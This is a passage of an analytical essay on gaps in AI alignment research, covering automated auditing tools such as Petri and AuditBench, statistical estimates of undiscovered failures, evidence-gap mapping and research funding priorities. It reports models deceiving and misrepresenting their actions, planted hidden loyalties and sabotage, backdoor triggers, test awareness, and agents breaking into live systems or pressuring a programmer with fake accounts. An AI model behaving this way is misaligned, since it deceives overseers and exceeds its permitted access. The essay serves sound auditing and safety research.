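Betley found the effect by asking an unplanned question. Researchers have since built tools that ask many more such questions than a person could. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A person describes a situation in a short "seed instruction". Anthropic says an automated agent then acts out the situation with the model under test, using simulated users and tools, and that Petri scores and summarises the results. The release post, *Petri*, reports that a trial with 14 models and 111 seed instructions found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse.

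People already had names for all of these, so the trial found new cases rather than new kinds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which used 181 seed instructions, came closer to finding something unexpected. Researchers reading Grok 4's transcripts noticed that it often did things nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. They also made the scenarios more realistic, which made Claude models about half as likely to show that they recognised a test. But the same changes hid some of the temptations so well that some models missed them. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, and says it did this so that people will see the results as neutral.

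Nobody knows how much a search like this misses in a real model, because nobody has a full list of what is there to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the behaviours themselves. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, into separate models. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing, which made 56 models. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

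With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%. A real search would be harder in some ways, because the investigator knew there was something to find and every planted behaviour was one that somebody had already imagined. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than today's best models, which might find more.

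The investigator's findings also depended on where it looked. When it could read summaries of Petri conversations, the number of runs in which it caught models that deferred too much to users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64. But the number in which it found a hidden behaviour about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Petri's standard seed instructions at the time concentrated on opportunities for serious sabotage. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives. A developer will therefore probably learn more from using several different auditors than from running one many times.

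Adding a person to an automated audit may help, at least in easy cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. They identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

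Red-teamers can also work without a fixed list of prompts. SURF, a tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting users for no good reason. It tries different kinds of prompt and concentrates on those that produce the failure. Using it, the researchers found that such failures are widespread in leading models. Somebody still has to describe the failure first, so SURF finds unexpected examples of a kind of failure that people have already thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that looks for unexpected changes in behaviour after somebody modifies a model, which is closer to what was needed for emergent misalignment. But it can only find changes that its set of prompts brings out, and it may miss rare ones.

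Real use creates situations that no tester designed. *Chunky Post-Training* notes that developers usually discover the full range of a model's failures only after release. Several of the incidents in 2026 happened before release, when agents reached real systems during training or testing. Scientific American described one case in which an OpenAI agent combined several security weaknesses and continued into a live system. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that an instruction to solve a task had "turned into something that was clearly unintended".

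These incidents were mostly not unknown unknowns, since davidad's 2023 list already included an AI that escapes confinement. People hadn't foreseen the details, such as a model creating fake accounts to pressure a volunteer programmer. Incident reports are good at supplying such details, but someone may already have been harmed by then, and OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the Medicare breach.

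Outsiders can ask questions that a developer's staff wouldn't. Anthropic invites anyone to contribute scenarios to Petri, and Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers credit people who submit new failures and consult the people affected by them. The evidence that this works is mostly anecdotal, but a strong example is emergent misalignment, which researchers outside OpenAI found by using the company's fine-tuning service. Such services also let people undo a model's safety training, but a company that restricts them to prevent misuse may lose discoveries too.

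### Estimating what nobody has seen

A search that finds nothing still provides some information. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

Suppose that testers run 3,000 conversations with a model and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

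(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

This is the "rule of three". For 3,000 trials it gives 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 conversations. If people have ten million conversations with it a day, nearly 10,000 of them could still be failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

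The rule covers failures nobody has imagined, but only if the testers would recognise one when they saw it. Testers who checked Betley's model only for refusals would have recorded no failure in the napalm conversation.

When testers do see failures, they can estimate how many kinds they haven't seen. Suppose that they have collected 200 failures and sorted them into 40 types. Twelve types occurred once, six occurred twice and the rest more often. The Good–Turing estimate is

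chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once / failures seen = 12 / 200 = 6%

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to pick any of the 200 failures and imagine it had come last. It would have been new only if no other failure was the same type, which is true of 12 of them.

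The 6% is the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If the 200 failures came from 100,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation will contain a new type of failure is about 12 in 100,000, or 0.012%.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) suggest using this estimate to decide when software is ready for release. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it can easily be too low in a single sample. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples with 25 reports, compared with 89% of samples with 100 reports.

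A stricter guarantee shows how weak the evidence from a small sample can be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the largest likely error. With 95% confidence and N independent observations, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

For 200 failures, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so the true chance of a new type could be as high as 42%, compared with the estimate of 6%. The formula allows for the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. With 20,000 failures, the margin falls below 4 points.

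Another formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of types:

types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

There are probably at least 12 types that nobody has seen, which would bring the total to at least 52. If many types have turned up once and few have turned up twice, many others have probably not turned up at all. The estimate is only a minimum because the missing 6% of failures could come from 12 unseen types, at about half a percent each, or from a thousand much rarer ones. It is also sensitive to small counts. If only three types had occurred twice, the estimated total would be 64.

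AuditBench suggests a different way to estimate how many faults a model has. If an auditor finds half of the planted faults and ten that nobody planted, the model may have about 20 unplanted faults in total. This assumes that unplanted faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but faults that nobody has thought of may well be harder to find.

### When the estimates go wrong

All these calculations assume that the observations are independent and come from the same situations people want to know about. Alignment tests often violate both assumptions.

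Automated auditors tend to produce failures in groups. If an auditor runs every scenario ten times, it will see most failures more than once. Hardly any type will then occur only once, so the Good–Turing estimate will suggest that the search is nearly complete, even though the auditor has only repeated the same scenarios. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the Good–Turing and Chao estimates to language models' output, has a similar problem because its data also arrive in groups. Averaging over many random orders smooths the curves but doesn't make the observations independent. The results also depend on how people define a type. A team that treats all deception as one type will see fewer new types than a team that distinguishes ten kinds.

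Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that their estimate describes the risk to users only if the reports come from real users' encounters. If a program generates the test inputs instead, the estimate describes how often those inputs cause a failure. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that nobody can fully specify the conditions that a machine such as a self-driving car will meet on a public road, and that these conditions keep changing after the design is finished. If 5% of real conversations are of a kind that the testers never tried, and the model fails in a fifth of these, those failures alone affect 1% of all conversations, ten times the 0.1% limit that 3,000 trials without a failure seemed to guarantee.

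Models also change, so each estimate applies only to the version tested. In ordinary software, one bug may hide others by stopping users from reaching them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the hidden bugs can't affect more users than the first bug does, so the estimate already allows for them. No similar limit applies to what fine-tuning can do to a neural network. Fine-tuning on six thousand coding examples raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 20% on questions unrelated to code. Nobody could have predicted this from clean trials on the original model, however many they ran.

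Some failures occur only under special conditions. Betley and colleagues trained models that became misaligned only when a message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, 3,000 ordinary test conversations have only about a 3% chance of including it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is the extreme case, because more tests of the same kind may never reveal the problem.

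Finally, the formulas don't account for how serious a failure is. The estimate would be the same whether the next new type was a strange way of formatting a table or an attempt to sabotage safety research.

A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one. If testers keep finding new types of failure, they clearly haven't finished, but a lack of new types may only mean that they have exhausted their own methods. Similarly, the last 50 benchmarks in the review of 210 showed no new patterns, but this is little evidence about work that the review's keyword search couldn't find.

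### Can anyone work on unknown unknowns directly?

Some alignment researchers accept that unknown unknowns may be the biggest problem in AI safety but doubt that anyone can study them directly. They would rather work on the worst failures people can already describe, such as scheming. A specific failure gives them something to build and test, and they expect many unforeseen failures to resemble the worst foreseen ones.

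The events of 2025 and 2026 partly support them. The incidents in which agents broke into real systems were mostly versions of dangers people had described years earlier. Even emergent misalignment was something researchers found while studying a specific question, what models know about their own behaviour, rather than through a general search for surprises.

But emergent misalignment did not resemble the failures that researchers worried about most. Betley and colleagues distinguish it from reward hacking and from wrongly generalised goals, because the harmful behaviour was scattered across subjects and served no apparent goal. Someone looking only for a model with a secret plan might have dismissed it as noise. The AuditBench results also show a drawback of concentrating on one kind of danger, since the conversations about sabotage made the investigator worse at finding an unrelated behaviour.

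When software engineers can't predict how other people will use their code, they have a sensible rule of designing it for at least three very different uses. Alignment researchers could do the same with their tools. A monitor that works against deception, flattery and careless teamwork is more likely to catch a new kind of problem than one tuned only to deception.

Researchers can't aim a project at a particular unknown unknown, but they can make themselves more likely to notice one, and some ways of doing so take little effort. After any fine-tuning, a team could ask the model a standard set of questions unrelated to the training, repeat each one many times, and have someone follow up the odd answers. If 5% of the answers to a question are misaligned, then by the rule of three, 60 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

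## How is a map of a field's ignorance drawn?

Once somebody has noticed a question, other people need to be able to find out that it is open, why, and what would close it. Most lists of open problems contain only the questions. Researchers in medicine, international development and environmental policy record more, and alignment researchers could borrow some of their methods.

### Mapping the evidence

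An evidence gap map is a grid that shows which studies exist on a subject. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) makes such maps for people who run or fund development programmes. The rows are interventions and the columns are outcomes, according to 3ie's *How to use evidence gap maps* (2024). On a map about schools, for example, the cell where "free meals" meets "exam results" would hold every study of how free meals affect exam results, and if the cell were empty, that would be a gap.

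White, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, explain how to make these maps for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social research. On a map about homelessness, each cell contains bubbles whose size shows the number of studies and whose colour shows the type of study and how much confidence it deserves. A team may have to screen 15,000 to 30,000 studies, and usually needs 6 to 12 months. Choosing the headings is often the hardest part. White and colleagues recommend a few broad categories over many narrow ones, because a large grid is hard to read and to sort studies into. They also suggest writing a dictionary with an example for each heading, and testing the headings on 20 to 30 studies. They warn that the people a team consults will want to see their own programmes named on the map. Alignment researchers would probably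 want their agendas named too.

Campbell's maps show which studies exist but usually not what they found, which is a serious drawback for alignment. If fifty papers used an honesty test that really measured politeness, the cell for honesty would look full. Empty cells are hard to interpret too. *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, which examines nursing reviews that found no eligible studies, gives three possible reasons: nobody has done the studies, the reviewers couldn't find or obtain them, or the reviewers' own rules excluded them.

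Some reviewers also record why each gap exists. *Research gaps identified during systematic reviews of clinical trials* describes a 2011 framework with four reasons: the existing results are imprecise, biased, inconsistent or not the right information. Alignment needs something similar, but these reasons are all about the quality of studies that reviewers can read, so they don't cover a result that a company keeps secret or a question that its employees are afraid to ask.

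### Grading the uncertainty

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, devised a matrix for analysts who use models to advise policymakers. They classify each uncertainty in three ways:

- Location is where the uncertainty lies in the analysis, for example in how people framed the problem, in the structure of the model or in the data.
- Level is how deep it goes. With statistical uncertainty, analysts can give probabilities. With scenario uncertainty, they can list possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is. With recognised ignorance, they understand too little to build good scenarios. Total ignorance is not knowing that one doesn't know.
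- Nature is whether the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or from variation in the thing itself. Whether a coin is fair is a matter of knowledge, but how a fair coin will land is a matter of variation.

A developer could use the same scheme when deciding whether to release a model. The rate of harmful advice in a random sample of conversations has statistical uncertainty, while whether the next generation of models will scheme is scenario uncertainty at best. Location matters because a precise failure rate helps little if the developer tested for the wrong failure. Walker and colleagues warn that an uncertainty's place in the matrix does not show its importance, since people may be deeply ignorant about something minor.

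Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP in 1990 as a way to write down a number together with its weaknesses. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to *Toolcatalogus*, a guide to such methods from the Dutch government agency PBL, spread covers inexactness, assessment covers unreliability, and pedigree covers weaknesses in the knowledge behind the number.

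An example comes from van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, who studied Dutch estimates of the polluting vapours that paint gives off. The estimate for 1998 was 52 thousand tonnes, give or take 15%. To find out how much the inputs deserved trust, they scored each one from 0 to 4 on four criteria. The assumed share of polluting chemicals in imported paint got 1 for how closely it matched what they wanted to know, 2 for its data, 1.5 for its method and 0 for independent checks. Its overall strength was therefore

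(1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0) / 16 ≈ 0.3

compared with 0.8 for the amount of imported paint. They then plotted each input's strength against its influence on the result. The assumption about imported paint was the most problematic, because it was both weak and influential.

Alignment test results could have pedigree scores too. In AISI's simulated exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to attack outsiders in 0.3% of runs. With enough runs, the spread around that number would be small. But the network was simulated, the newer Claude models often suspected a test, and nobody had an independent measure of how Mythos 5.1 behaves when the stakes are real. A pedigree score would show these weaknesses beside the 0.3%.

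### Typologies in AI research so far

Several researchers have applied typologies of ignorance to AI, but mostly to other questions. Rueß and Burton open with Rumsfeld's remark about known and unknown unknowns, then sort the sources of uncertainty in a machine, such as a car's emergency brake, into its surroundings, its sensors and the software that interprets the sensor data.

In *Position*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) apply Kerwin's map to AI agents that offer help before anyone asks. They argue that designers treat an agent's ignorance as low confidence about things it already represents. An agent built this way can be confident and wrong, or miss a consideration that nobody gave it. They reviewed six types of system and found that none fully supported the discovery of unknown unknowns.

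Their subject is what an agent and its user do not know during a task, whereas a map of alignment research shows what researchers do not know about the agent. An agent might judge the limits of its own knowledge perfectly while its developers have no idea whether it would sabotage them. Yu and colleagues' sorting of 210 safety benchmarks is closer to such a map, but it covers tests rather than open questions.

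### Five questions to ask about each gap

The procedure below combines ideas from these methods, but none of their authors proposed it.

Drawing the map starts with writing the gap as a question. The term "research gap" is too loose on its own; *Key stakeholders' perspectives and experiences with defining, identifying and displaying gaps* reports that one review found 12 definitions of gaps in health research. For example, the topic "deception" could become the question "How often does this model tell users something that its own notes contradict?" If people can't agree on what would count as an answer, the wording is ambiguous and they should fix it first. The mapmaker also names the group that lacks the answer, because a company may know something that everyone else does not.

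The mapmaker then asks:

1. Does anyone hold the answer? Developers, former employees and researchers in neighbouring fields may have it. If they do, the remedy is to publish it, share it privately or search more widely.
2. Is there an accepted answer that may be wrong? If so, the gap may be a distortion, and somebody should compare the answer with a measurement that doesn't share its faults.
3. Would asking carry a penalty? If so, the gap is a taboo, and people who want to work on it need protection.
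4. Does a feasible method exist? If so, and nobody uses it because they consider the question someone else's subject, the gap is untopical. Otherwise it is ordinary incompleteness, and the remedy is to carry out the research or, if there is no method yet, to look for one.
5. Is there a proof that no method can work? If the proof covers the exact question, the gap is undecidable, and people should ask a narrower question.

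This order saves work because asking around usually takes less work than research, and if somebody already has a correct answer, the mapmaker needn't ask whether a method exists. Accepted answers come next because people who trust a wrong answer see nothing to investigate. A mapmaker should still go through all five questions, since a company might both hide a failure rate and measure it badly.

Each entry should record the kind of ignorance, its cause, a remedy, the evidence for the classification and the date. Kind and cause need separate columns because the remedy for missing data may be an experiment or disclosure, depending on why the data are missing.

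### Eight gaps from alignment research

The table applies the procedure to eight gaps from earlier sections, as they stood in December 2026. The labels come from Smithson, but he did not classify these gaps.

| Question | Whose gap | Kind | Cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power did a developer use to train its newest model? | Everyone outside the company | Incompleteness | Secrecy | Disclosure | Strong: the company has the number |
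| Do agents built on the same model make the same mistakes? | The whole field | Incompleteness | Few people have tested it | Compare teams that share a model with mixed teams | Moderate: experts called it open, and experiments have only begun |
| Does a higher score on a safety benchmark mean a safer model? | People who rely on the scores | Distortion | Many scores rise with general capability | Measure what capability doesn't explain | Strong for models up to 2024, but needs repeating |
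| Do newer Claude models attack outsiders less because they are better aligned? | Anthropic and AISI | Distortion, incompleteness | The models often suspect a test | Search records of real use and build more convincing tests | Moderate: a model may suspect a test without writing so |
| Do agents that behave well alone also behave well in teams? | Developers who test one agent at a time | Untopicality, incompleteness | Habit | Test teams as well | Moderate: a few tasks, mostly with one company's models |
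| Which faults in a company's models would embarrass it? | The company's own researchers | Taboo | They expect the company to block the paper | Protection, or funding from outside | Weak: one former employee's account |
| Will a program ever take a forbidden action, for every possible program? | Everyone | Undecidability | Logic | Build only programs that people can check | Proof |
| What does a person want, judging by behaviour alone? | Everyone | Undecidability | Different goals can produce the same behaviour | State assumptions about people, or use other evidence | Proof |

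For the newer Claude models, "distortion" comes first because the fault is in the measurement. If AISI ran the same exercises another thousand times, it would know the attack rate more precisely but still not know whether alignment explains it. Some readers will disagree with the label and say that the AISI team simply lacks information, since it suspects that its results make the models look better than they are and has said so. Someone who takes the 0.3% at face value is unaware of the problem, so a full map would have separate entries for that person and the team.

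"Undecidability" is also a debatable label for the question of inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies only without assumptions about people, and we rely on such assumptions when we work out what our friends want. The label therefore depends on the words "by behaviour alone". If a mapmaker dropped them to save space, the question would become a hard case of incompleteness, which research on how people make decisions could narrow.

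### Would someone else draw the same map?

If two people often sort the same gaps differently, the map mostly reflects who made it. Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* that sorting studies into categories can introduce subjective bias. The usual check is for two coders to apply the same written definitions independently and then compare their labels.

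Suppose that they classify 40 gaps and agree on 28, or 70%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If both coders use "incompleteness" for 35% of the gaps, "distortion" for 25%, "untopicality" for 20%, "taboo" for 15% and "undecidability" for 5%, then two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree in

0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.25

or 25% of cases. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

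kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

The coders achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses this scale to compare surgeons' judgements but calls its boundaries arbitrary. With only 40 gaps, the margin of error is about 0.19 either way. The eight gaps in the table would be far too few for a useful test.

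Kappa is low when coders agree only because they give nearly everything the same label. If both coders used "incompleteness" for 80% of the gaps and each of the other four labels for 5%, chance agreement would be 0.65, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.14.

The standard formula allows only one label per gap, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, so it doesn't fit a map that allows several. The simplest solution is for each coder to mark one label as the main one. Statisticians have also developed versions of kappa for items with more than one label, such as the one in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*.

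Something close to this has worked in medicine. Boguslav, Salem and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge*, had two people mark statements of ignorance in 60 papers on nutrition in pregnancy and sort them by what kind of knowledge was missing. Their agreement was above 80%, but the measure did not correct for chance, and they started from papers in which software had already marked likely words, such as "unknown" and "contradictory". They also worked only with ignorance that authors admitted in print. Coders judging whether a question is taboo, or whether an accepted result is wrong, would probably agree less often.

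Disagreements can be informative. Van der Sluijs and colleagues had experts discuss the evidence together to correct one another's blind spots, then score it separately, and kept the differences in their scores. To measure agreement, however, coders should label before they discuss, because discussing first would raise the kappa. Choosing coders with different backgrounds also helps, since two people from the same laboratory may agree by making the same mistake.

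### Counting gaps or weighing them

A reader of the finished map will want to know which kind of ignorance dominates. The answer depends on whether one counts the gaps or weighs them. Suppose that a map contains 20 cases of missing data, each with a weight of 1, and three distortions, each with a weight of 10:

missing data: 20 × 1 = 20

distortions: 3 × 10 = 30

Missing data is the most common problem, but the distortions matter more in total as long as one distortion weighs more than 20 / 3 ≈ 6.7 times as much as one case of missing data. If it weighed only five times as much, missing data would dominate. Publishing this break-even point lets readers see whether their own weighting would change the result.

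The paint study suggests how weights could be set. A gap deserves a high weight if the answer strongly influences some decision and the current basis for it is weak. But people face different decisions. A regulator who has to approve a model this month may give most weight to misleading tests, while a team planning ten years of research may care more about what nobody has studied.

Another weakness of counts is that a mapmaker can change them by rewording a question. "How often do agents fail?" becomes ten gaps if someone asks it separately for ten industries, although nobody knows any less than before. The ten parts should then share the weight of the original question. Evidence maps can similarly count one study many times. White and colleagues mention a Canadian study of housing for homeless people that accounts for about 20 entries on the homelessness map.

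### Objections to drawing a map

Unknown unknowns have no row, because nobody can write down a question that nobody has thought of. Walker and colleagues' matrix omits them too. Its columns stop at recognised ignorance, although their scale of uncertainty extends to total ignorance. A mapmaker can at least track how quickly reviewers add questions to the list. If the tenth reviewer adds as many new questions as the second did, the list is far from complete, but a list that has stopped growing may also be incomplete.

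The mapmaker's own blind spots also shape the list. *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)* explains that a team chooses its framework first and then plots the evidence on it, so a gap can appear only where the framework has a place for it. The table above has this fault, since none of its eight questions is about how chatbots affect their users. Walker and colleagues recommend that peer reviewers fill in the matrix again, in case the original analysts overlooked something. Publishing the plan in advance would also help, because readers could see whether the mapmaker changed the categories after seeing where the gaps fell. According to Khalil and colleagues, more than 70% of mapping reviews include no such plan.

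A published map may lead everyone to work on the same gaps. 3ie's *Evidence gap maps* recommends the maps to funders as a way to see where more investment is needed and to avoid duplicating research. But if ten funders read the same map and each pays for work on the largest gap, they will duplicate one another's research. White and colleagues advise including studies that are still under way, which would reduce this problem if funders reported their grants promptly. Some duplication is worth paying for, since a second team may find that the first was wrong. The neglect of questions that the map leaves out is harder to prevent, because funders may take a question's absence as a sign that it doesn't matter.

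Maps also go out of date quickly. Saran (2020), in *Evidence and gap maps*, recommends updating them every year, and 3ie has published at least one "living" map. Alignment research can change a lot within a year. For example, the first experiments on shared mistakes among agents appeared in the same year that Bengio and colleagues listed the question as open. A map that took 12 months to make could therefore be out of date when it is published.

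White and colleagues suggest publishing in stages, beginning with the studies that are easiest to find. Language models could speed up the search, but people would have to check the results, since one review of alignment research contained titles that a model had apparently invented. Mapmakers can also save effort by updating some entries less often than others. The proof about arbitrary programs will still hold in fifty years, but the entry on newer Claude models may need rewriting after the next release.

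## How should research effort be divided among the gaps?

To divide money among the gaps, funders usually estimate each topic's importance (how much good an answer would do) and its tractability (how much progress extra money would bring), then multiply the two. Some include a third factor, neglectedness, because the first million dollars spent on a topic usually achieves more than the hundredth. Multiplying gives low priority to serious problems that money can't help with and to easy problems that hardly matter.

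### What experts would fund

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied this rule to 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written key papers in these areas, to rate the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

The experts rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

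| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
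| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

With so few raters, the order means little. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen to 19.83, putting it third. More experts rated two lower areas. Sixteen rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, which came sixth, and about as many rated evaluation methods, which came fourteenth. Both areas concern misleading tests, so the survey's better-supported results favour work on distortion.

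The survey may also lack scores for some of the most neglected topics, because areas with few researchers have few people to rate them. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. They chose which areas to rate, so some were probably rating their own work. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

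Still, the experts ranked every area involving interactions between agents in the top 30, although the field had mostly overlooked these areas. They did so more than a year before the 2026 experiments in which teams of agents behaved worse than single agents.

Tractability ratings depend as much on how tractability is defined as on who does the rating. O'Brien and colleagues count eight areas that experts considered very important but not tractable with $10 million and two years, though their table lists nine. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Extracting information that a model contains but doesn't output scored 4.25 and 3.25. These ratings assume that budget and timeline, so they don't show that the problems are hopeless. A government with $200 million and ten years could reasonably start with these areas, because few other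 funders can take them on.

A promise score also doesn't measure benefit per dollar. Two experts can both "strongly agree" that an area would significantly reduce a risk when one has a 10% reduction in mind and the other 90%. Other surveys cover narrower or different questions. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts rated topics in AI security for importance and for a version of cost-effectiveness that also counts how far others are already addressing the topic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts how severe 24 risks are. Their answers help in judging importance, but a severe risk may need a new law more than new research.

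### What an answer is worth

A funder can often do better than a five-point scale by asking what decision a finding would change. The value of information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after learning something first.

Suppose that a company is about to release a model. There is a 10% chance that the model has a fault that would cause a loss of 100, in whatever unit one likes. Delaying the release to look for the fault and repair it would cost 15. Without a test, releasing has an expected loss of

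0.1 × 100 = 10

which is less than 15, so the company should release. A perfect test would let it delay only the faulty models, and its expected loss would be

0.1 × 15 = 1.5

Perfect information is therefore worth 8.5, and the company should not pay more than that for any research on the question.

Real tests make mistakes. Say that this one catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. The company delays whenever the test flags a model, which happens in 8% of cases because the model is faulty and in 18% although it is sound. In another 2% of cases the model is faulty and the test misses it. The expected loss is

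(0.08 + 0.18) × 15 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.9

so the test is worth 10 − 5.9 = 4.1.

The test has that value only if someone acts on the result. About 31% of flagged models are faulty (0.08 / 0.26), so releasing one has an expected loss of 31. If a delay cost 40, the company would release flagged models anyway and the test would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing to a company that expected other people to bear nine-tenths of the loss, because releasing a model known to be faulty would then cost the company only 10, less than the delay. Outsiders may have to pay for such a test, and they would also need some way to make the company act on the result.

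Now suppose that the company believes the test catches 80% of faulty models, but it really catches only 20%. The company still delays every flagged model and releases the rest, so its expected loss is

(0.02 + 0.18) × 15 + 0.08 × 100 = 11

The test now flags faulty and sound models equally often, so its results don't help the company tell them apart. This is worse than having no test, because the company delays sound models needlessly and prevents no more harm than it would by delaying models at random.

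The same method gives the value of checking a test. If the test is equally likely to be the good one or the useless one, the company's best policy is still to use it, with an expected loss of 8.45. A study that revealed which test it had would lower this to 7.95, the average of 5.9 and 10, a gain of only 0.5. If the study also showed how to repair the useless test, the expected loss would be 5.9 in both cases, a gain of 2.55. Over 20 releases that rely on the same test, the total gain would be 51. This is a good reason to prioritize checking tests that many developers share, and to fund repairs as well as criticism.

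These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance that a new model has a serious fault. The calculation is still useful with rough numbers, because people have to state which decision the research would inform. Funders see a proposal to study deception differently once they ask who would do what if the study found deception.

### Why a field should not put everyone on its best idea

Funders who read the same evidence may all back the same approach, so the best study for one funder to support may not be the best choice for the field. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that what is rational for each scientist can be bad for the scientific community.

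Imagine ten researchers and two approaches to a problem. If all ten work on approach A, they succeed with probability 0.5. If five work on A and five on B, the probabilities are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. Approach B looks much worse, but if the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52

Splitting the group is slightly better because the last five people add little to A.

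The advantage is small, and it depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4 + 0.2 minus the chance that both do, so splitting beats 0.5 only if the chance that both succeed is below 0.1. If the approaches are independent, that chance is 0.08, and splitting gives 0.52. If B could succeed only where A did too, splitting would give just 0.4. Two alignment methods may look different but fail together if both assume that people can recognise a good answer when they see one.

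Kitcher simplifies the mathematics by assuming that only one approach can work. In one of his models, n people on an approach succeed with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k shows how quickly extra people help. With N people in all, the best number to put on A is

(kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

For ten people, with k = 0.3, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.3, the best number to assign to A is about 6.2. Six people on A and four on B have a 71% chance of success, compared with 57% if all ten work on A.

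Ambition can produce a similar split without anyone being told to work on the worse approach. Suppose each researcher wants to win a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to get it. Each person's chance then shrinks as more people join their approach. With the numbers above, researchers would switch until eight worked on A and two on B, which gives a 68% chance of success. This isn't the best division, but it is much better than everyone working on the approach the evidence favors.

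Ambition is less effective at drawing researchers to an approach that needs many people before it produces anything. A researcher who moves to it alone achieves nothing, so has no reason to move. Kitcher observes that laboratory heads can solve this problem by taking their whole group with them. A funder could do the same by offering one grant to a team of five instead of five separate fellowships. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) similarly argues that a good distribution depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on self-interest.

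In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be largely right. But people remember du Toit partly because his side was right, so the example doesn't show that every unpopular theory deserves support.

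### Explorers and followers

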